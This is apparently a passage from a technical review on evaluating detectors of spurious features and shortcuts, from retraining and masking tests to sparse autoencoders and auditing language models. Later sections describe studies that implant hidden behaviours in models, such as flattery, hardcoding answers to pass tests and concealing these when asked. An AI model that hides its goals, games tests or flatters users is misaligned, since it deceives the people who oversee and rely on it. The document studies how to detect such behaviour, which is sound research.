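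| Remove by size, fine-tune head only | Lower | 19.1% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.7% |

Full retraining can reveal little about a method's scores, as the SmoothGrad column shows. Accuracy was 84.2% with only the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels and 83.5% with only the highest-scoring tenth. Fine-tuning only the head separates integrated gradients more clearly from the other methods, but no method beat random removal in the last row. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did well in both head-only tests. Accuracy was 96.5% when its top pixels were kept. Removing the pixels with the largest scores reduced accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 32.9% for random removal.

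The reported 100-fold speed-up is a calculation that assumes training on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs, or passes through the data. In the experiments, head-only fine-tuning used a tenth of the data for 10 epochs, while full training took 30, 80 or 300 epochs depending on the dataset, so fine-tuning processed 30, 80 or 300 times fewer training examples. The tester also saves time by computing attribution scores for only a tenth of the training images.

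The new tests have three weaknesses. First, mask leakage now raises the attribution method's score, because a pattern of kept pixels that reveals the label improves accuracy. The L2X method that Jethani and colleagues examined encoded its prediction in the choice of a single pixel, so it would score very well in keep-and-retrain. Freezing the hidden layers makes such a code harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

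Second, the tests may favour integrated gradients, because they replace the removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses to represent a missing feature.

The third and most serious weakness is that Cai and colleagues treat agreement with an expected ranking as evidence that their tests work. On theoretical grounds, they expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. Results with planted shortcuts give reason to doubt this ranking, since the gradient's L2 norm recovered two-token shortcuts from BERT better than integrated gradients did.

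Integrated gradients also did poorly in a test on ImageNet with Swin-T, a transformer. Keeping only the top tenth of pixels ranked by the method gave 9.9% accuracy, compared with 8.0% for random pixels and 42.9% for a smoothed version of the method. One possible cause is that effects cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. An experiment with planted features could show whether the test or the attribution method was at fault.

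### Which variants still describe the original model

We can compare the tests on the example with the director's name. A test that describes the original model should give different results for the name, which the model uses, and the ID number, which it doesn't.

| Test | Name flagged (correct) | ID number flagged (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | 90% | 90% |
| Keep and retrain | 90% | 90% |
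| Keep, fine-tune head; hidden layers discard the ID number | 90% | 50% |
| Keep, fine-tune head; hidden layers retain the ID number | 90% | 90% |
| Remove, same model | 50% | 90% |

Full retraining produces both false positives and false negatives, and fine-tuning all the layers can fail too, because the model can learn to use the ID number. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but it does so by replacing the model whose explanation is being tested.

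Head-only fine-tuning keeps more of the original model, and it gives the right answer if the hidden layers have discarded the ID number. But hidden layers often retain information that the model doesn't use. In Achara and colleagues' hair-colour experiment, a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the activations of a model that didn't depend on gender. A new head could start using such information, so this test shows what information the hidden layers make available but can't show whether the original model uses it.

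Among the variants here, only ROAD without retraining and the later method of Madsen and colleagues measure the output of the model that the detector examined. The later method does so only if the detector examined the model with masked fine-tuning. Both are deletion tests with better protection against unfamiliar inputs, but they can still miss a cue if the model can use another one instead.

Full retraining is more useful for deciding what to do about a shortcut than for confirming it. Suppose an intervention on the original model has shown that it relies on the director's name. The developer removes the name from the training data, and the new model is just as accurate on ordinary test data. The new model may have learned to judge the reviews properly, or it may now rely on the ID number instead. To find out, the developer has to run the detector on the new model and test the features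 it flags.

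## Testing on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label

An *out-of-distribution test* evaluates a model on data where the spurious feature relates to the label differently than in training. For "Spielberg", testers could collect film reviews that mention the director, half of them positive and half negative. To find out whether a model relies on the name, they can run it unchanged on the reviews where the name predicts the wrong label. Or they can remove the flagged words, retrain, and see whether the new model does better on new data. A gain after retraining is weaker evidence that the detector was right, because many other things can cause it.

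### Making two features disagree

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two classes, X and Y. Every passage in X was in Spanish and contained code, and every passage in Y was English prose. Language and code both predicted the class perfectly, so accuracy on similar passages couldn't show which one the model used. The researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language.

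They scored each model by the average log-odds in the two conflicting groups,

D = ½ [log(p(X)/p(Y)) on Spanish prose + log(p(Y)/p(X)) on English code].

D is positive if the model follows language and negative if it follows code. If the model gives X a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose and Y a probability of 0.88 on English code, the log-odds of those answers are 3.9 and 2.0, so D is about 2.9.

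The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They could predict D fairly well by giving each feature a single number, its *strength*, and subtracting one strength from the other. On pairs not used to calculate the strengths, this method picked the winning feature 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies is therefore at particular risk of learning another feature that correlates with lying in its training data.

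A value of D near zero can mean that the model gives language and code equal weight, or that it gives nearly every passage the same label. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the training runs produced a model of the second kind. Such a model has high log-odds for language in one group and equally high log-odds against it in the other, so D is close to zero. Testers should report the two groups separately and train several models.

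Which feature a model learns to use can also depend on how the features are paired. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood. When the confident training passages were sad instead and the hedged ones happy, it learned to sort by confidence.

Accuracy on conflicting data can also hide a shortcut. Suppose Spanish adds 5 to the log-odds of X and English subtracts 5, while code adds 8 and prose subtracts 8. On English code, the log-odds of X are 8 − 5 = 3, a probability of 95%, so the model classifies all the conflicting passages by whether they are code. But switching from English code to Spanish code raises the log-odds by 10, to 13. A tester has to compare probabilities or log-odds, as well as accuracy, between passages where the features agree and passages where they conflict.

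### How Wang and colleagues chose words to mask

Wang and colleagues used new data to test the effect of removing flagged words. They chose the words in four steps:

1. *Attention.* They took the attention weights that BERT's last layer uses to build its summary of a text, multiplied each by the predicted probability, and made it negative if the prediction was negative. Averaging over all texts gives ā for each word, and the word's score is log(ā/Σā) − λ/log(1 + c). Here c is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the penalty for rare words.
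2. *Comparison across datasets.* They ran the same model on two datasets, rescaled the scores on each to between 0 and 1, and ranked the words by the difference.
3. *Synonym substitution.* They replaced each remaining word with synonyms and dropped it from the list if the model's accuracy barely changed.
4. *Human checking.* If the crowd workers said that a word didn't determine the sentiment, it counted as a true shortcut.

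The printed formula in the first step is undefined for some words, because it takes the logarithm of a word's share of the total, which can be negative. This may be why the top words listed for SST-2, such as "terrific" and "impeccable", all express praise.

Only the third step intervenes on the model. In a complaint about a bread container, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. This suggests that the model relies on the word "bread", although the odd English of "keep loaf I made fresh" may also have affected the prediction. Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, because a shortcut helps on some texts and hurts on others. If replacing "Spielberg" made the predictions wrong for 10 positive reviews and right for 10 negative reviews, accuracy would stay the same although 20 predictions had changed.

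The next table gives the precision at 10, which here is the share of the top ten words that people confirmed.

| Dataset | After attention | After comparison | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Yelp | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The annotators judged the words, not the model, so random words such as "Tuesday" and "ladder" would score close to 1.00. The rise on SST-2 therefore shows that the later steps removed words of praise and blame, but not that the model relied on the remaining words. The annotators' judgement of the task is also debatable, since they confirmed "recycled" as a shortcut for SST-2, although it is usually a complaint in a film review.

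A test on short biographies of surgeons and physicians is more informative. The dataset's creators had cut the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians to a tenth to encourage models to use gendered words, which is close to planting a shortcut. Six of the detector's top ten words were on the creators' list of twelve gendered words, and nine of the twelve were in the detector's top 50.

### What happened after masking

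Wang and colleagues then masked the confirmed words at test time, in the training data, or both. Masking only at test time is a deletion test on the original model, while the other two require training a new model. ROAR also masks and retrains, but a fall in accuracy counts in the detector's favour there, whereas a rise does here.

The table shows accuracy in percent when a model trained on one kind of review was tested on another.

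| Training → test | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

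The largest gain in accuracy is from 71.45% to 72.82%, for the model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on SST-2. All the SST-2 percentages in the table match whole numbers of sentences out of 872, the size of the SST-2 validation set, so this gain amounts to 12 sentences. It would be significant at the 0.05 level in a standard paired test only if there were at most 37 sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong. Wang and colleagues give one figure per condition, with no repeated training runs, so the gain could be due to chance. For the model trained on SST-2 and tested on electronics reviews, masking in training lowered accuracy from 84.30% to 84.13%.

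These pairs of datasets are also a poor test of many shortcuts. Kitchen reviews seldom mention Spielberg, so relying on the name will rarely cause a model to make errors on them, and removing the shortcut can't improve its accuracy much. Other film reviews, in which the name appears equally often with both labels, would test the flag directly.

Wang and colleagues also tested kitchen reviews with a flagged word that the original model got wrong. Its accuracy on these is zero by definition. Masking in training raised it to 0.24, evidently a proportion rather than a percentage. But accuracy on all kitchen reviews with a flagged word stayed at 99.15%, so the new model made about as many new mistakes as it corrected. Almost any retrained model would do better on examples chosen because the old one got them wrong.

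The results for the biographies show why a smaller gap between groups isn't enough:

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking gendered words only in the training data cut the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.48 to 0.86 points, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting model as fairer. However, the gap shrank because accuracy for women fell from 99.50% to 92.40%, while accuracy for men fell only slightly. One possible cause is that the test data contained gendered words, which were absent when the model was trained on the task. When the words were masked in both the training and test data, the gap was 4.60 points and overall accuracy almost returned to its original level.

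Accuracy by gender can also hide the shortcut. If female surgeons are as rare in the test data as in the training data, a model could label every woman a physician and still score very well on women. A tester should report accuracy for each of the four combinations of gender and occupation.

### Other explanations for a gain

Masking may help whichever words the tester chooses, because it can act as *regularisation*, any change to training that stops a model from fitting the details of its training data too closely. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) masked random tokens while training models to identify the language of each word in mixed Spanish and English text, then tested the models on mixed Nepali and English. Masking 10% of tokens raised the F1 score of a multilingual BERT from 0.739 to 0.759, but masking 50% lowered it to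 0.677. Their method draws new random masks throughout training, while Wang and colleagues always mask the same words, so the effect may differ in size. Still, a gain of a point or two from masking a detector's words needs to be compared with the gain from masking random words.

The same doubt applies to larger gains. *DBR* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) uses integrated gradients to flag tokens, then trains a model to give similar outputs with and without them. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same. Li and colleagues accept that the flagged tokens may be genuine evidence for the label, so they mask them more often when a separate model can confidently predict the label from those tokens alone. But both test sets target reliance on word overlap between two sentences, and masking almost any word in one sentence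 reduces that overlap. Random masking might therefore have produced some of the gain.

The new data usually differ in other ways too. The model trained on kitchen reviews with masking got 98.60% on electronics reviews but 72.82% on SST-2. SST-2 consists of single sentences about films, so length, vocabulary and style could all contribute to the 26-point difference. A change that helps a model handle short texts would raise its score on SST-2 without affecting any shortcut.

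A shortcut can also predict the label in both the training data and the new data. If critics on two websites tend to praise Spielberg, a model that relies on his name will do well on both. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports an extreme case from synthetic tests on medical data. A reference model called OracleID scored exceptionally well in the new environment while relying completely on the spurious correlation there. When the researchers reversed an extremely strong correlation between training and testing, ordinary models did worse than chance, which made the shortcut obvious. A tester therefore has to check the correlation in the new data by counting how often the flagged feature occurs with each label.

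Finally, the new model may have switched to another shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites work in which reducing one shortcut increased a model's dependence on others. If the second shortcut works better on the new data, accuracy rises even though the model still relies on a shortcut.

### Word correlations that survive rebalancing

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to weaken thousands of correlations at once. They also devised a way to look for the resulting bias in ordinary test data, even if those data contain the same correlations. For a word such as "Spielberg", they divided the test examples into a *usual* set U, where the label is the one that goes with the word in training, and an *unusual* set N, where the label is different. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on U.

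Their permutation test asks how often a gap at least this large would arise if the model's correct answers were spread at random over both sets. For one word, with m correct answers in total and u of them in U,

p = Σ C(|U|, k) C(|N|, m − k) / C(|U| + |N|, m), summed over all possible k ≥ u.

Suppose a model gets 76 of 80 positive Spielberg reviews right and 12 of 20 negative ones. Then m = 88, u = 76 and p is about 0.0002. Serrano and colleagues pool the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, so they need only one test per model.

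They then gave each training example a weight, chosen to divide every common word as evenly as possible between the labels. This reduced the imbalance on SNLI, QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same), but increased it on MNLI, where the words were already fairly balanced. The table shows the average imbalance of single words and of word pairs, and the largest p-value among three RoBERTa models. Each cell gives the value before and after reweighting.

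| Dataset | Imbalance, single words | Imbalance, word pairs | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 2 × 10⁻²³ → 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.053 → 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ → 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

After reweighting, the evidence of bias was weaker but still very strong on SNLI and QQP. Pretraining can't fully explain the remaining bias, because LSTMs trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets.

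The word pairs suggest one explanation. Reweighting could divide "Spielberg" evenly between the labels while "by Spielberg" still appeared more often with the positive label and "from Spielberg" with the negative one. A model could then still learn a correlation from the longer phrases.

A second explanation is that the counterexamples lack variety. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance this word alone, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, but the model would still train on only 13 different counterexamples. The experiment with Spanish and code supports this explanation, because the effect of adding counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the training data.

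The permutation test's p-value depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the gap, so testers should also report the accuracy on each set. Examples that go against the shortcut may also be harder or of lower quality. Most SNLI examples with "favorite" are neutral, because the premises describe photographs and a photograph seldom shows what someone's favourite is. The exceptions may be odd sentences that any model would find difficult. Even when a detector correctly flags "nobody", rebalancing the data may bring only a small gain, because the model can learn the same correlation in another form.

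### Retraining only the last layer

A model that fails when the shortcut points to the wrong label may still have learned the genuine feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to separate landbirds from waterbirds using pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% when the birds were on a plain grey background. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey pictures, so the first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

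Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting, the method of retraining the last layer that Ravuru and Srivastava later used with UNMASK. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the birds, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. It failed when a simple shortcut predicted the label perfectly and the genuine feature was much harder to learn, because the network had not encoded the genuine feature well enough for a new last layer to use.

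The old and new models have identical activations before the last layer, but the old one relies much more on the background. A detector that examines only those activations would give the same result for both models.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why a last layer might rely more on the spurious feature. The usual training penalty is the sum of squared weights, which favours small weights. If the background changes the activations five times as much as the bird does, a weight of 0.2 on the background has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the bird, but its penalty is 0.04 instead of 1. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks without anyone identifying the shortcut, so results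 on new data can improve even if a detector hasn't flagged the right feature.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of groups in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer tended to help only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, so the retraining itself doesn't cause most of the gain. A tester who uses a detector's flags to form the groups should therefore also retrain the last layer on data with the original imbalance, and on groups formed from a random feature.

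A model can still rely on the shortcut after a large gain in accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. The table gives accuracy before and after they retrained the last layer.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
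| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |

Le and colleagues define worst-group accuracy as accuracy on the group that did worst before retraining, and by that measure it rose by 21 points. But the lowest accuracy of any group after retraining was 77.72%, for benign lesions without a patch. Activation maps also showed that some parts of the network responded to both lesions and patches. Such maps can highlight a patch just because it stands out, but the accuracies also suggest that the retrained model relied on patches, since it did much better with a patch than without one for both classes. One possible reason is that the retraining data, which was meant to break one shortcut, introduced another. Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto the malignant photographs, so the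 model may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

### Controls for a masking experiment

To credit a gain to the detector's flags, a tester should train models with several different lists of masked words:

- *Random words of matched frequency.* For each flagged word, the tester picks an unflagged word that occurs in about as many training texts. Several such lists show how much masking helps by itself.
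- *Equally correlated words.* These match the flagged words in both frequency and correlation with the label, but the detector did not flag them. If masking them helps just as much, the detector has added nothing to a word count.
- *Genuine words.* Masking words such as "terrible" should lower accuracy. If it doesn't, the test can't distinguish genuine features from spurious ones.

Each list needs several training runs from different random starting points, with the same starting points for every list. The test data should contain the flagged words with both labels, and the tester should report separately the examples on which these words mislead. Invented accuracies for "Spielberg" and similar names illustrate a convincing result:

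| Words masked in training | Reviews where the name misleads | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% |
| Flagged names | 75% | 85% |
| Random, matched frequency | 62% | 86% |
| Equally correlated, unflagged | 63% | 85% |
| Genuine | 55% | 72% |

Masking the names raises accuracy by 15 points on data where they mislead, and random masking raises it by 2, so 13 of the 15 points are specific to the flagged names. If the gain were the same in both columns, regularisation would be a better explanation. The tester should also repeat the comparison with another way of removing the shortcut, because the ranking of detectors in the UNMASK study reversed when the retraining method changed.

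Even this result is about newly trained models, so the model already in use still needs to be tested separately on the reviews where the name suggests the wrong label.

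## Testing detectors on language models and reward models

A sentiment classifier answers only "positive" or "negative", so a tester can measure its reliance on "Spielberg" as a shift in one probability. A chatbot's answer can be any text. The tester has to pick a behaviour, write a yes/no question that detects it in a single response, and sample many responses to estimate how often it occurs. Reliance on a feature of the prompt is then the change in that rate when the tester edits the feature,

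Δr = r(behaviour | edited prompt) − r(behaviour | original prompt).

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. A prompt asked the model to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function can return anything from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b and left the rest of the prompt alone, only 1 of 30 responses had the error. The change in the error rate, Δr, is −0.83, so the model relied on the names.

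Free text also puts no limit on the features a model might use. The name of an input, the order of a list or the user's employer could all matter, and counting words in a labelled dataset won't reveal most of these. Testers can rarely retrain a large language model without a flagged feature, because training is expensive and most of them don't have the training data. They also use different detectors. They may look for a suspicious component inside the model, have an agent question the model, or simply ask the model to explain its answer.

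### Sparse autoencoders and the spurious correlation removal score

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. For a list of activations x, it computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of h are called *latents*, and there are usually many more of them than there are activations. Training minimises

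‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then work out what each latent represents from the texts that activate it. If a latent for female names is active while a model assesses job applications, it is a candidate shortcut.

Nothing in this training checks that a latent matches a concept, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that it does. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, test this with the *spurious correlation removal score*. One of their experiments uses short biographies of professors and nurses, with gender as the unwanted concept:

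1. Build a biased dataset that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced one that contains all four combinations.
2. Run the language model on the biased biographies, record its activations, and train a linear classifier to predict the profession from them. This classifier learns to use gender as well as profession.
3. Train another linear classifier to predict gender, and select the latents that contribute most to its output.
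4. Set those latents to zero, which removes their contribution to the activations, and measure the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced data.

The score compares the improvement with the largest one possible,

S = (A_ablated − A_baseline) / (A_oracle − A_baseline),

where A_baseline is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the oracle reaches 0.90, the score is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5.

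A score of 0.5 can mean that the latents captured only part of the information about gender, or that they captured all of it along with some information about the profession, which the classifier then lost. The score is also unstable when the baseline is close to the oracle. With a baseline of 0.88 and an oracle of 0.90, a gain of one percentage point gives a score of 0.5.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and usually removed 20 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. It reconstructed the activations slightly less well than some others. For most designs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved the reconstruction but lowered the removal score. They suspect that large autoencoders split a broad concept such as gender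 into many narrow latents, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. The Matryoshka design had no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender poorly.

The number of latents active at once also matters. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a new way to train autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, this method scored slightly below standard training when about 110 or fewer latents were active at a time, and above it when more were active. An autoencoder with more active latents is less selective, so these results contradict the paper's conclusion that the method helps more as the autoencoder becomes more selective.

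The removal score can't show that a language model has a shortcut, because the biased classifier is a separate model. The testers planted its shortcut by building a dataset that taught it to use gender, much as testers plant shortcuts in ordinary classifiers to test detectors. The language model supplies the classifier's input activations, but it never predicts a profession, and its own writing about professors might be the same for men and women. To test that, a tester would have to remove the latents while the model writes and check whether the text changes. The testers also used gender labels to choose the latents, so a high score doesn't show that a developer could have found the shortcut without already suspecting it.

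### Finding hidden behaviours with an agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test the whole search for an unknown behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble shortcuts. One kind of model gives only positive feedback to users who work at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so the user's employer affects its judgement of the user's work. Another kind flatters every user, and a third expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

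The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to reveal it. One method used only responses that concealed the behaviour, and a stronger one, KTO, also used responses that revealed it as examples of what to avoid. The researchers applied every combination of implanting and concealment method to each of 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

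An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
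|---|---|
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are *black-box* tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to start its answer with chosen words. "Assisted" means a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool. Without this help, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

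*White-box* tools read or change the model's activations. Honesty steering, for example, adds a direction that is meant to make the model more honest. On models given the weaker training to hide, five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% if they were trained on conversations. After the stronger training to hide, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for both kinds of model.

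The best tool's lead depended just as much on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker training to hide the behaviour and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall rate across the four equal-sized groups of models was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on conversations. One likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents will reproduce similar text when it continues raw text. On models trained on conversations with the stronger training to hide the behaviour, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

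Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. One hidden behaviour was to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder found latents about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code rather than checking for hardcoded answers. The tool's output did contain a useful clue in this case, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people left open whether the explanations or their readers were at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026.

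The success rate doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so it measures detection but not false alarms. An agent that always listed flattery among its ten guesses would succeed on every flattering model without investigating anything. A tester can estimate this effect by checking how often the guesses about one model match the behaviour of another. Llama may also have odd habits that no one implanted, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them.

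### Whether results on implanted behaviours transfer

The differences between groups of models in AuditBench could partly reflect how strongly each model shows its behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) control for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They implanted three harmless behaviours in two language models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that the versions showed a given behaviour about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

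They then tried to identify the behaviours with four white-box methods. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy varied widely between training methods, even though the models showed the behaviours about equally often. No training method made identification easiest for every behaviour and model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't seem to explain the variation, but they checked this only for the cake models.

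Most of the training methods take a finished chatbot and train it on new data about the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic method on one model whose full training data are public. They altered part of the data used in its original preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In almost every comparison on the resulting models, the activation oracle and a detector that steers the model's activations did worst or second worst.

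The behaviours were even harder to find after *distillation*, in which a student model learns a behaviour from ordinary-looking responses written by a teacher model that already has it. The activation oracle was right 16.3% of the time on students, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. Its accuracy was only 5.6% when the students' teachers had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of the unnatural style of its data, and that students don't pick these up because their teachers write normally.

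Mixing in unrelated training data is another way to make implanted behaviours more realistic, but its effect on detection was inconsistent. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The source of the data also mattered. When the researchers replaced existing text about submarines with synthetic text, the behaviour was as frequent as before but generally harder to find.

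A detector's score on one implanted behaviour therefore depends heavily on the training method used to implant it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each detector on models made with several training methods, including distillation, and reporting how often each model shows the behaviour. Their models are small and the behaviours are harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. The variation is still a good reason not to use a single percentage from AuditBench to estimate how well a tool would do on a natural behaviour.

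### Predicting the outcome of an experiment

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues avoid implanted behaviours altogether. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. To collect such edits, they built a system called CHIVE:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
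2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes/no question that detects each one.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the model writes 30 new responses and a separate language model answers the yes/no question for each.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported investigations remain.

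The explanation may still be wrong, so the researchers use only the measured outcomes as right answers. Each test item contains a description of a behaviour and an edit, and a claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces errors from chance, since the difference between two rates based on 30 responses each can have a standard error of up to 13 points.

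A predictor then reads the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions, it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three language models as predictors.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
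| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in plain English. Neither it nor the other tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was similar for a second model, for different numbers of tool calls, and without the filters the researchers had used to remove vague or confounded claims.

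One failure involved a request to look up the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video platform, in which the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", a famous streamer whose name was also the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour, so Gemma had been copying the default. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and they led the predictor to conclude that the default didn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified the source of the name and favoured the right answer.

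More generally, the natural-language autoencoder's output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. The causal link appeared in the output for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these claims and for 30% of the claims where the edit made no difference. These clues were mostly redundant, since adding them to predictions based on the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

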